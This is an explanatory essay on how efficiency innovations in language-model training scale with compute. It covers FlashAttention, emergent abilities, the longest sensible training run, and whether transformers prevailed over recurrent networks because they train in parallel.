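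A gain can also shrink with scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla approach, assuming that study was right. The gain falls from about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to 1.1 at 10¹⁸, then rises to 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Forethought also cites a paper which found that removing poor text from the training data helps small runs but hurts very large ones.

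If an innovation's gain grows with scale, rising compute can make that one innovation look like a steady stream of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, the gain in Forethought's example would rise by about 46% per year without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues also project that mixture-of-experts transformers improve by 63% per year relative to the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They project no improvement relative to dense transformers, because they assume a constant twofold gain over that design.

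Such projections are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues measured small models and extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, which gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML gives 6,930-fold for the same period. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

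### Sorting seven innovations

Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-e Guess*, sorted seven innovations by whether their gains grow with compute. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little, or even does harm, at low compute. They later revised the study as *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the version by Sanderson and colleagues mentioned earlier.

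| Innovation | What it does | Class | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets tokens draw on each other through attention | Dependent | 10–50 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Uses only some parameters for each token | Dependent | 7–11 |
| Sparse attention | Limits which earlier tokens each token draws on | Dependent | 4.84 |
| Multi-query attention | Shrinks the stored data reread for each new token | Dependent | 1 in training, up to 12.1 in inference |
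| FlashAttention | Moves less data during attention | Independent | 2–4 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of tokens by rotating lists of numbers | Independent | 1.7 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Independent | 1.67 |

These estimates come from earlier publications. For rotary position embedding, a model with 65 million parameters matched one with 110 million after the same number of training steps, a ratio of about 1.7. Such a comparison gives only one point on f(C), so it can't show whether the gain grows with scale.

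The evidence for growth is often indirect. Foley and colleagues call multi-query attention compute-dependent largely because developers adopted it when models became big enough for memory to be a problem. But the 12.1-fold gain comes from a small translation model in 2019, whose time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The speedup already existed at small scale, and developers needed it more as models grew.

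Foley and colleagues also mention a third class, "compute-unlocking" methods, which let developers use more compute. Their examples are software that splits training across many chips and training with fewer bits per number. They leave this class out because such methods generally have no compute-equivalent gain. That made sense for their study, but it excludes some of the speedups most likely to lead to new capabilities.

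### FlashAttention's missing gain

To test the classification, Foley and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 with nanoGPT, a public training program. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, says in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the model had about 165 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for a full nanoGPT run. The team added one innovation at a time and measured how soon the model reached the error that the baseline had at 25,000 and 50,000 steps.

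| Change to the baseline | Final error | Training time (minutes) | Chip utilization | Gain at 25,000 steps | Gain at 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49 | 330 | 11.3% | – | – |
| Layer normalization | 3.39 | 341 | 11.0% | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| Rotary position embedding | 3.44 | 355 | 10.5% | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| FlashAttention | 3.49 | 250 | 15.0% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.49 | 329 | 11.4% | 0.91 | Never matched |
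| First three together | 3.34 | 290 | 12.9% | 3.14 | 3.03 |

By these figures, FlashAttention made training less efficient, although it reached the same error 80 minutes sooner. The apparent loss is partly due to a mistake in the calculation. Foley and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying the number of steps by the chip's utilization, so a program that kept the chip busier seemed to use more compute. With FlashAttention, utilization was 15.0% instead of 11.3%, so the chip did about a third more arithmetic per hour, but the run was shorter by nearly the same factor. Without the utilization term, FlashAttention's gains would be about 0.94 and 1.08.

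The revised study used two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. FlashAttention's gain was 1.06 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger one. But training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. The measure counts only FLOPs, so it reflects almost none of the time saved. The gain of 2–4 in the classification table is a ratio of running times, so it isn't comparable with most of the other gains there.

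FlashAttention's gain, measured by time, was 1.28 for the smaller model and 1.51 for the larger one, so it may have grown with scale. Two runs are not enough to establish that, and the speedup also depends on the chip and the length of the text. Still, the result shows that an innovation that looks compute-independent when measured in FLOPs can look compute-dependent when measured in time. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits savings in time and energy, as well as changes that make training more stable.

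The revised experiments do little to confirm the classification. A compute-independent gain should stay about the same as models grow, but the three compute-independent innovations together had a gain of 3.48 for the smaller model and only 1.80 for the larger one. The compute-dependent innovations never had a gain above 1, which is consistent with their helping only at larger scales but also with their never helping. For the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention had reported gains below 1 even though they ended with a lower error than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the study's formula.

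Both models were tiny by current standards, and the team stopped some runs before the error had levelled off. It also never trained a mixture-of-experts model. Josephson acknowledges that the classification rests on published results and these runs, not on tests at many scales.

### Progress when compute stays fixed

Gains that grow with compute make it harder to predict how fast AI would improve if training runs stopped getting bigger. Forethought compares two models of research. In one, most gains are constant, and researchers draw ideas from a single pool that bigger training runs don't change. A method with a gain of 3 today will still have a gain of 3 in two years. In the other, most gains grow, and each increase in compute makes a new pool of methods worth using. A method with a gain of 3 today might have a gain of 100 later. It would also be easier to discover, because even a clumsy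 version would clearly beat a well-tuned older method.

People can use the second model to argue that progress would be slow at fixed compute. If gains grow with scale, part of past progress came from rising compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that progress came from the switch to the transformer. If this pattern continues, a limit on the size of training runs would slow AI more than earlier estimates implied.

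But the same model also gives a reason to doubt that the future will be like the past. Suppose compute rises to 10³² FLOPs and then stops growing. Researchers might find many methods that work at that scale but were useless at 10²⁷, and the number of methods in earlier pools is weak evidence of how many there would be. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could make fast progress at fixed compute more or less likely, depending on one's other beliefs.

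Josephson leans toward expecting slow progress. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent innovations. That probably overstates their share, which is about three quarters on a logarithmic scale, based on the training gains in the classification table. He also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are done at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal a gain that grows with scale.

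Epoch AI's essay on software progress also leans toward the view that progress would be slow at fixed compute, but it cites some evidence against this. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, according to the essay. If better data keeps helping at a fixed scale, a limit on compute would matter less.

### Where the three views agree

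For gains that grow with scale, this view supports the claim that a large enough speedup is a new capability. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOPs on the method whose gain rises from 2 to 1,000. If the trend continues, matching the resulting model with the old method would take about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, or 13,000 times as much. That is more than six times the rough limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs given earlier for a three-month run on H100s, so no developer could match the model simply by using more compute.

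Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be a real example of a gain that grows with scale. Forethought thinks it probably is, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training has any successes to reinforce. But nobody has measured f(C) for it.

For constant gains, the third view agrees with the price view. With a gain of 2, the old method would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the same model, and a developer with more money or time could do that. Supporters of the price view can also point out that the growing gain is finite at any given budget. Byrnes describes a limit on optimizations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and a gain with such a limit can't keep growing with compute.

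FlashAttention is hard to place under this view. Under the classification, its gain is compute-independent, which would put it among the innovations that only make existing capabilities cheaper. But f(C) is a function of compute and leaves out memory limits, which matter most for long texts.

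## When a constant-factor speedup makes a computation practical

Suppose a new program runs three times as fast as the old one at every scale. If returns to compute are smooth, this speedup makes models somewhat better or cheaper, as the price view predicts. But if there are thresholds, it could make an impractical computation practical. Whether a speedup can give models a new capability therefore depends on what the thresholds are and whether developers can get past them in other ways.

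### Four limits on a computation

A computation can be impractical because it needs too much memory, takes too long, costs too much or responds too slowly.

Memory is the strictest of these limits. A model with 50 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 100 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on a GPU with 80 gigabytes. Making the model 25% smaller lets the program run, but after a 10% reduction it still stops with an error. A faster program that needs the same memory doesn't help. Attention tables for long texts can also exceed the GPU's memory, as can the keys and values that a model stores as it generates text.

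But a memory limit is absolute only for a particular program on a particular machine, since the owner can get past it by adding a second GPU or using a slow disk.

Developers can usually cope with a long running time by waiting or using more chips. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's two-week training run would take less than two hours on xAI's Colossus supercomputer. Running time is a strict limit only when the result is needed by a certain time. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute, but a threefold speedup makes it useful.

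Budget is an even less strict limit, because a developer who can't quite afford a training run can train a slightly smaller model, and someone else may have more money.

A person reading a chatbot's answer can wait a few more seconds, but some machines must react within a fixed time. A model that has to respond within a tenth of a second can write only about 20 tokens at the 4.8 milliseconds per token calculated earlier for Llama 3 8B. More chips can share the work on each token, but the model normally has to finish one token before it starts the next, so spending more on chips helps less here than in training.

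So there are real thresholds, but most apply to one machine, one program or one deadline. For AI developers as a group, most can be expressed as an amount of money or a delay.

### How far a speedup reaches

The benefit of a speedup depends on how quickly the cost of a computation grows with its size. If the cost grows as N^p, where N is the size, a k-fold speedup multiplies the largest affordable N by

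k^(1/p)

With a fourfold speedup, a computation can handle an input four times as large in the same time if its running time grows in proportion to input size, but only twice as large if running time grows with the square of input size, as it does for attention. Under the square relationship, FlashAttention's 5.7-fold speedup of attention in GPT-2 medium would let the model process a text about 2.4 times as long in the same attention time.

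The returns look even smaller for prediction error. If the avoidable part of a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain), then tripling C reduces that part by only about 5%, since 3^(−0.05) is about 0.95. Halving it would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much effective compute.

Speedups also rarely apply to a whole program. If a part that takes up a fraction f of the running time becomes k times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

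1 / (1 − f + f/k)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that work which can't be divided among processors limits the speed of parallel computers, a principle known as Amdahl's law. "Overhead alone would then place an upper limit on throughput", he wrote in a passage quoted in *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017).

Suppose attention takes up half of a model's running time on texts of 1,000 tokens. Making attention 5.7 times as fast makes the whole model only 1.7 times as fast, and even infinitely fast attention would only double the model's speed. With texts of 10,000 tokens, attention takes 100 times as long and the rest of the model about 10 times as long, so attention's share of the running time rises to 91%. The same 5.7-fold speedup now makes the whole model about 4 times as fast. Speeding up one part of a program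 by a constant factor can thus speed up the whole program by a factor that grows with the length of the input.

### Waiting instead of optimizing

A developer without the faster program could wait until the old one becomes affordable. If the available compute grows by a factor of G each year, a k-fold speedup brings a computation forward by

ln k / ln G years

The 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues cite includes rising spending. If spending stayed constant and only hardware improved, at about 30% per year, the wait would be much longer:

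| Speedup | Wait if budgets grow 4.1-fold per year | Wait if only hardware improves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 9 months | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 20 months | 8.8 years |
| 1,000 | 4.9 years | 26 years |

A threefold speedup saves only nine months for a developer whose budget is growing quickly. If investors stopped increasing their spending, it would save about four years, so the price view is more convincing during an investment boom than after one.

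Astronomers worked out the logic of waiting long before the boom. In a tongue-in-cheek 1999 paper, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's computers, and its owner waits s months before buying one, the total time is

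s + N × 2^(−s/18)

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, the total time spent waiting and computing is shortest when the owner waits until the calculation would take 18 / ln 2, or about 26, months. Any calculation that would already take less time than that should start immediately. For a calculation that would take 41.2 months today, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and finish 26 months later, about three months sooner than by starting at once.

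*Computational Asteroseismology* describes a specialized parallel computer built to make a search method for studying stars feasible. Soon after the machine was ready, processors were four times as fast, and a smaller, cheaper machine with 16 of the new processors could have done the same work. *Simulations* (2012) makes a similar argument for waiting for faster hardware but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

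Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to AI in *The longest training run*. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget who has to finish a model by a certain date. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. If the compute available per dollar grows at a continuous rate g per year, the run that gets the most from the budget lasts 1/g years. They put g at 0.281 from hardware progress alone, which gives a run of about 3.6 years. Better algorithms add 0.541 to g and shorten the best run to 1.2 years.

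Epoch AI later updated its estimate of the longest sensible training run to 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, assuming that algorithms improve threefold per year and hardware 1.35-fold. Training runs for the largest language models had grown 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, give or take two years.

This would limit how long a training run can be and still be worth starting. A developer could complete a 26-month run on the chips it can afford, but it would do better to wait. A threefold speedup would cut the run to just under nine months, making it worth starting.

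However, developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 training runs and found that the average run used GPUs about two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. Longer runs also got more compute per dollar, which suggests developers could have got more for their money by training for longer. The paper concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that the model doesn't describe how developers chose the length of past runs.

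Most of the model's upper limits still held, since the longest run in the data lasted six months. Sevilla replied that he still expected a limit of about a year, but that developers mostly weigh improving their AI model further against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. A nine-month difference can decide which company has a capability first, but it is a much weaker reason to say that the capability would have been impossible without the speedup.

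Better use of existing chips has also contributed little to the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 per year and accounts for about 7% of that growth, though it had figures for only 22 models.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The case for thresholds would be stronger if models acquired abilities suddenly. Even when average error falls by only 5%, a model might go from failing to succeeding at one of the many tasks the average covers.

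*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. It lists dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. On a set of arithmetic problems, the sharp rise came at about 2 × 10²² training FLOPs for GPT-3 and 10²³ for Google's LaMDA.

In another test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general design and about eight times as much compute, so the obstacle had been scale.

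Wei and colleagues didn't think an ability had to appear at a fixed scale. Better training data, for example, might produce it with less compute. Efficiency innovations could therefore produce an ability early, if the jump in ability is real.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to get L digits right, and has a probability p of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For five digits:

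| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

GPT-3's chance of answering an arithmetic problem fully correctly seems to jump suddenly as the models get larger, but when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the answers by counting wrong digits, they found steady improvement. When they used more test problems, even the small models were right slightly more often than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

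Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the correct answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered partial credit an incomplete explanation because it doesn't account for jumps on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward.

Partial credit can also be misleading. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 7,000. People who need a correct sum care about the all-or-nothing score. The budget sense of capability requires a model to do a task reliably, so the steep curve from all-or-nothing scoring is the relevant one.

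A smooth curve of accuracy against compute can also be steep enough for a constant-factor speedup to matter. Berti and colleagues quote accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. Wei and colleagues list training compute of 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3 models of the two larger sizes, a ratio of about 13. Schaeffer and colleagues use a formula in which accuracy equals e^(−E), where E is the model's total error over the answer. For accuracy to rise from 8% to 80%, E must fall from 2.5 to 0.22, a factor of about 11, which is almost in proportion to the increase in compute.

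If E follows a power law between those two points, three times as much compute would raise the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8% to about 40%, but the largest model's only from 80% to 92%. This is a rough calculation from two measurements, although the same curve gives about 0.6% for the smallest model, not far from the actual 1%. The same threefold gain that lowers average error by 5% can therefore make a large difference on a task the model is just beginning to learn.

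### The debate since 2024

Later research suggests that scoring does not cause all of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that on some tests, scores improved only after the average prediction error fell below a certain level. The threshold remained when the researchers used the probability of the correct answer instead of all-or-nothing scores. If abilities depend on prediction error rather than model size, a method that reaches the same error with less compute should also produce the abilities sooner. This isn't guaranteed, since Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models had the same average error but very different abilities.

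Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation that draws on both sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add long numbers, varying the random starting values, and tested the models on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Researchers who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth trend, depending on luck.

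The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. They also found a real minimum size, since single-layer models never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

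In individual runs, the probability of the right token jumped when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, and this recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that something inside the model changed suddenly, at least for simple tasks in models with up to 410 million parameters.

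Evidence from larger groups of models points to gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. That doesn't rule out jumps in individual models, because an average over many models will look smooth if each one jumps at a different point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

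Faster training can also help when success depends partly on luck, because developers can try more often. If a run has a 30% chance of producing an ability, three independent runs with the compute one used to need raise the chance of at least one success to about 66%. Developers of the largest models would probably use the saved compute for a single bigger run instead, which also made success more likely in the experiments on small models.

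## Whether the transformer succeeded because it trains in parallel

Within a few years of its publication in 2017, the transformer replaced recurrent networks as the standard design for language models. One common explanation is that transformers train faster, because they process all the tokens in a training text at once, while recurrent networks have to process them one at a time. If this is the whole explanation, one of the biggest changes in the field was a speedup, and recurrent networks should do as well once someone finds a way to train them in parallel. But the transformer also changed how a model stores and looks up information from earlier in the text, which might have made it better even without the speedup.

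### Reading a text one token at a time

A recurrent network summarizes everything it has read in a list of numbers, its state, and updates that state after every token. The best-known type is the LSTM, which dates from 1997. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, write the update as

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × c̃_t

Here c_t is the state after token t, and c̃_t is new information that the network might add to it. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old state to keep, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the new information to add. The network calculates both gates and the new information from the current token and its own output at the previous token. That output depends on the previous state, so the network can't start on token 100 until it has finished token 99. This is true even in training, when the whole text is available from the start.

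A transformer has no such dependency within a layer. In training, it can compute the queries, keys and values of all tokens at once, fill in the whole table of attention scores and blank out the scores for later tokens. The layers must still run in order, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the text. The trained model still has to generate an answer one token at a time, as a recurrent network does.

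The original transformer paper compares three kinds of layer, including the convolutional layer, in which each token draws on a fixed number of neighbours. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and k is the number of neighbours. O(n) means a quantity grows in proportion to n, and O(1) means it stays the same however long the text is.

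| Layer | Arithmetic | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | O(n² × d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n × d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k × n × d²) | O(1) | O(log_k n) |

The last column concerns the path between words rather than speed. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a long text has to survive an update at every later word, while attention connects any two words directly. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues expected this shorter path to make links between distant words easier to learn.

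Attention takes less arithmetic than recurrence only on short texts. With d = 512, as in the smaller of the two main models in that paper, attention takes about a tenth as much arithmetic as recurrence on a sentence of 50 tokens. The two take the same amount at 512 tokens, and at 8,192 tokens attention takes 16 times as much.

Parallel training also helps more when texts are long, because a recurrent network can process many short texts side by side. Vaswani and colleagues trained on batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language. If every sentence has 25 tokens, an LSTM can read the first token of 1,000 sentences together, then the second token of each, and finish in 25 steps. But if the texts are 8,192 tokens long, only three fit in the batch, and the LSTM needs 8,192 steps that handle three tokens each. If an H100 has to reread the network's parameters at every step, it needs nearly 300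 texts at once to reach full speed, so three texts would use only about 1% of that speed. Developers can use bigger batches, but memory limits how many long texts they can process together.

### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation and trained it on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours and the big one 3.5 days. They compared it with earlier systems using BLEU, a score that measures how closely a translation matches human translations:

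| System | German BLEU | German training FLOPs | French BLEU | French training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English-to-German translation, the base transformer beat GNMT, Google's recurrent system, with a seventh of the compute. On English-to-French, the base model did worse than both older systems, but the big transformer beat them with about a sixth of the compute each of them used.

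Like the transformer, the convolutional network ConvS2S processes all tokens of a training text at once. The base transformer still scored about two points higher on German translation with a third of the compute. So parallel training alone was not enough to make a design competitive with the transformer, even in 2017.

These FLOP figures don't show whether the transformer needed less arithmetic or just used its chips more efficiently. Both transformer figures equal the training time multiplied by eight GPUs and about 9.5 × 10¹² FLOPs per second per GPU, which suggests that Vaswani and colleagues estimated them from training time instead of counting operations. If they did the same for the older systems, the figures for recurrent networks include time when the chips were idle.

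### The gap per FLOP

Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers by the number of operations used in training. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They subtracted 1.9 from the prediction error as unavoidable and compared the avoidable error that remained. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reduce the avoidable error to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5.

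The avoidable error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The transformer's gain grows about 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, by the formula for f(C) given earlier. Extending the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a gain of about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues write that *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed a 60-fold gain to the change from LSTMs to transformers, but that paper's median estimate was the 7.2-fold gain given earlier, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

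Extended further, to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs in 2023, the estimate breaks down as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer trained by OpenAI's 2020 recipe | 352 | 72% |
| From that recipe to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

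The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total. MIT FutureTech, the lab that did the study, gave 91% in a summary of an earlier version, but for a larger compute budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Changes made to the transformer after 2017 mattered little in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues tested them one at a time on a model with 3.6 million parameters. A newer way to encode word order made the model 1.44 times as efficient, a newer activation function made it 1.17 times as efficient, and changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from moving the normalization step to the start of each block. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be about 3.5 times as efficient as one with four of its components reverted, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suspect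 that an old component does more harm in a modern model than among the old components it was designed to work with.

The comparison counts operations, so it doesn't include the time an LSTM leaves its chip idle. The 7.9-fold and 29-fold gaps therefore come from the architectures and their settings, and any speed advantage from keeping the chip busier is additional. If the LSTM used its chip only a tenth as efficiently as the transformer, a 29-fold gap in FLOPs would become a 290-fold gap in training time.

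The extrapolated figures are much less certain. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, and the 2023 budget is 130,000 times that. Even the 29-fold gap may involve some extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve doesn't reach that error level until roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The LSTMs were also smaller than their parameter counts suggest. The largest had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represented each with 384 numbers, so about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters were in the table that translates between tokens and numbers, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent part.

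The experiment may understate the transformer's advantage because all the models processed texts of only 128 tokens, which leaves attention few distant words to connect. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. Some of the transformer's lead per FLOP could therefore come indirectly from its speed, since researchers can run more experiments to tune a fast design.

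### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

The best test would be to remove the training bottleneck from recurrent networks and see whether they catch up with transformers. Several groups have done something close to this, mostly by changing the network so that it can be trained with a method called the parallel scan.

The parallel scan works for updates of the form v_t = a_t × v_{t−1} + b_t, where a_t and b_t don't depend on earlier states. Suppose one token halves the state and adds 1, and the next halves it and adds 2. Together they take a quarter of the state and add 2.5. A chip can compute this combined update without knowing the state, so it can merge all neighbouring pairs of updates at once, then merge the merged pairs, and so on. A text of 1,024 tokens takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

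The LSTM's update already looks like this, except that its gates and new information depend on the previous output. Feng and colleagues removed that dependence, so each gate depends only on the current token, and made a few other simplifications. They reported that the result, minLSTM, rivals transformers on a range of tasks. It has at most 38% of the parameters of an ordinary LSTM of the same dimensions. Without that dependence, though, what the network forgets can no longer depend on what it has already read. Feng and colleagues argue that stacking several layers makes up for this, because the upper layers receive tokens that the lower ones have already combined with earlier text.

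The largest study of such a design is of xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 380 runs of a version that trains in parallel with 292 runs of a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and most of them trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM had the lower prediction error at every compute budget. Part of the reason seems to be that its recurrent layers need less arithmetic than attention on texts of this length, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. The best models of each design had about the same error when they were the same size.

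Some of the team work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and Llama 2's design was two years old at the time. Still, this result is nearly the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found, and it comes from much larger models.

Both minLSTM and this version of xLSTM became parallel by giving up a nonlinear update of the state. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple tried to keep it. They treat the states at all L positions as the unknowns in one system of equations and solve it with Newton's method. The program guesses every state, then computes how far each guess is from what the update rule would produce from the guess before it. It approximates the rule by a straight line near each guess, which turns the corrections into a recurrence that the parallel scan can solve. After three rounds of corrections, the answers were accurate enough in all their tests. For 512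 tokens, that takes about 27 scan rounds instead of 512 steps.

In general, this method would need a d × d table of numbers for every token, which takes too much memory. Danieli and colleagues therefore restricted the recurrent cell so that each number in the state depends only on its own earlier value and the input, and left the mixing of different numbers to later layers. With this restriction, they measured speedups of up to 665 times over step-by-step processing. They trained LSTM and GRU models (the GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM) at up to 7 billion parameters and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba2, a popular recurrent design with a linear update:

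| 7-billion-parameter model | Perplexity (lower is better) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 | 69.7% | 63.8% | 76.7% |
| ParaLSTM | 9.16 | 62.9% | 59.1% | 75.2% |
| ParaGRU | 9.19 | 65.8% | 59.8% | 76.7% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 62.2% | 60.9% | 75.0% |

All three recurrent models predicted text better than the transformer. The other columns test common sense without worked examples. The models' ranking is less clear there, since the transformer beat both of Apple's models on WinoGrande. Danieli and colleagues also trained the models on roughly the amount of text that Chinchilla's rule recommends, but developers now often train models of this size on much more.

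Gundlach and colleagues found a large gap where Danieli and colleagues found almost none, but they tested very different LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a 2010s-style LSTM with a single recurrent layer. Danieli and colleagues took a modern transformer, replaced its attention with recurrent cells and kept nearly everything else, including the deep stack of layers and the feed-forward networks between them. They also borrowed two components from Mamba. So a good part of the gap per FLOP may come from the rest of the transformer's design rather than from attention. The gap also may not keep growing as the extrapolation assumes. The two studies used different data and scales, so comparing them can't settle this.

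The recurrent results suggest that parallel training was nearly a requirement for large language models, and that attention was only one way to achieve it. They also complicate the price view. Once Newton's method has converged, it gives the same states as processing the text step by step, so a developer with enough time could have trained the same ParaLSTM without it. The 665-fold speedup applies only to the recurrent cells, so the whole model would gain less. But if the slow method made training even 100 times as long, a two-week run would take nearly four years.

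### What attention still does better

Average prediction error can hide a weakness in one skill. Recurrent networks are worse than transformers at finding a specific detail in a long text, such as a phone number on page 3. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and can read any of them directly, while a recurrent network has to fit everything into a state of fixed size, where new information may overwrite old.

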